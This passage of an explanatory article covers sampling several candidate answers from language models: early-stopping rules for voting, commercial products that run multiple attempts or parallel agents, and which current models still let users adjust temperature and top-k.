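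Without a verifier, sampling can stop when enough candidates agree. A cautious rule stops only when the remaining candidates could not change the winner of the vote. With a maximum of 64 candidates, that takes at least 33 identical answers, so the rule always saves less than half of the samples. A looser rule could draw four candidates, stop if they all agree, and otherwise draw the other 60. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the four agree on the right answer 81% of the time, and the average number of candidates drops from 64 to 15.

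In the earlier voting example, where the leading wrong answer has a probability of 40%, four candidates agree on it in under 3% of cases, so the software nearly always generates all 64 candidates. The software would also stop early on a question where the model is confidently wrong. This has almost no effect on voting accuracy, because a vote among 64 candidates would have picked the same wrong answer, but it can reduce coverage, as the early-exit rule of Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe did.

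### Products that run several attempts

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers the method openly. *Codex CLI features* explains that a user who sends a task to the cloud version can ask for one to four attempts. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which invited users to "explore possible solutions and pick the best approach". OpenAI calls this best-of-N, with a person as the verifier. Reading four sets of code changes takes a person far longer than the software would take to generate a fifth, so a large n would be of little use here.

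Other products do extra work that users don't see. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 have a pro mode that performs "more model work" and returns a single final answer, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, describes the work as multi-pass reasoning that has the same price per token but typically uses more tokens. It is unclear from either description whether pro mode draws independent candidates or how it would choose among them. By contrast, Gu and colleagues describe the Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 as a mode in which the model follows several independent lines of thought and then gives one solution.

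Earlier pro models were priced separately. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $180 per million output tokens, and some requests took several minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro*. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens under a promotion that ran until at least 21 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. A user could therefore have bought nine GPT-5.6 Sol answers for the price of one GPT-5.5 Pro answer of the same length, then chosen among them by voting or using a judge.

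Many products run agents in parallel without drawing several candidates for the same task. OpenAI's multi-agent feature splits a task into independent parts and combines the results. Anthropic added dynamic workflows in October 2026, in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases, for example to review hundreds of documents. Each agent does different work, so the extra runs shorten the job, but no part is attempted twice. Fable 5.2 comes closer to using a verifier at high effort, where Anthropic has seen it start other agents to review its own work. Anthropic says these agents can make up a large part of a session's cost.

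Some published scores are based on several attempts at each problem, and what they mean depends on how the attempts were combined. KARL's best scores are for the merged answer a user would receive. Epoch AI's ten-run score for GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath is coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one run.

### Who can still change the temperature

The strongest commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests when a GPT-6 model uses reasoning. On some of these models, users can set the temperature if they turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. OpenAI now recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work.

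Anthropic has similar restrictions, which also cover top-k. Its interface has rejected any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k since Claude Opus 4.7, and its newest small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, can reject them too. The reference for one of its programming libraries marks top-k as deprecated because models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not accept it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still does, but Anthropic notes that the model's text may lack the company's watermark, a hidden signal that text is AI-generated, when a user changes the sampling settings.

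| Model | Temperature | What the developer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not adjustable | Choose an effort level |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Choose an effort level |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5 | Not adjustable | Test several effort levels |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adjustable | Default settings keep the watermark |
| Qwen3 (downloadable) | Adjustable | T = 0.6, top-k = 20, top-p = 0.95 |

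Turning off reasoning to control the temperature is rarely worthwhile on hard questions, where reasoning matters most. OpenAI also offers this option on GPT-6.1 Terra, but suggests starting at medium reasoning effort and raising it if the better answers justify the extra time and tokens.

Users of the strongest models can still draw n candidates by sending the same request n times, then vote on, score or merge them as before. The provider's settings determine how much the candidates vary, and users can add variety only by changing the prompt, the effort level or the model. Research on mixing temperatures, and especially k values, therefore applies to these users only if the provider does the mixing.

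People who run a downloadable model control every setting, including the order in which the software applies temperature and cut-offs such as top-k. They pay for chip time instead of tokens, and answers generated together can share one processed prompt.

The developers' recommended temperature and top-k are a reasonable starting point, but they do not change with the number of samples. Gu and colleagues followed the recommendations, which for Qwen3 meant a temperature of 0.6 and a top-k of 20 whether they used one solution or 64. For programming problems with 16 or more candidates, Orly and colleagues' measurements support a higher temperature for Qwen3-8B. A top-k of 20 can also rule out some answers no matter how many samples are drawn.
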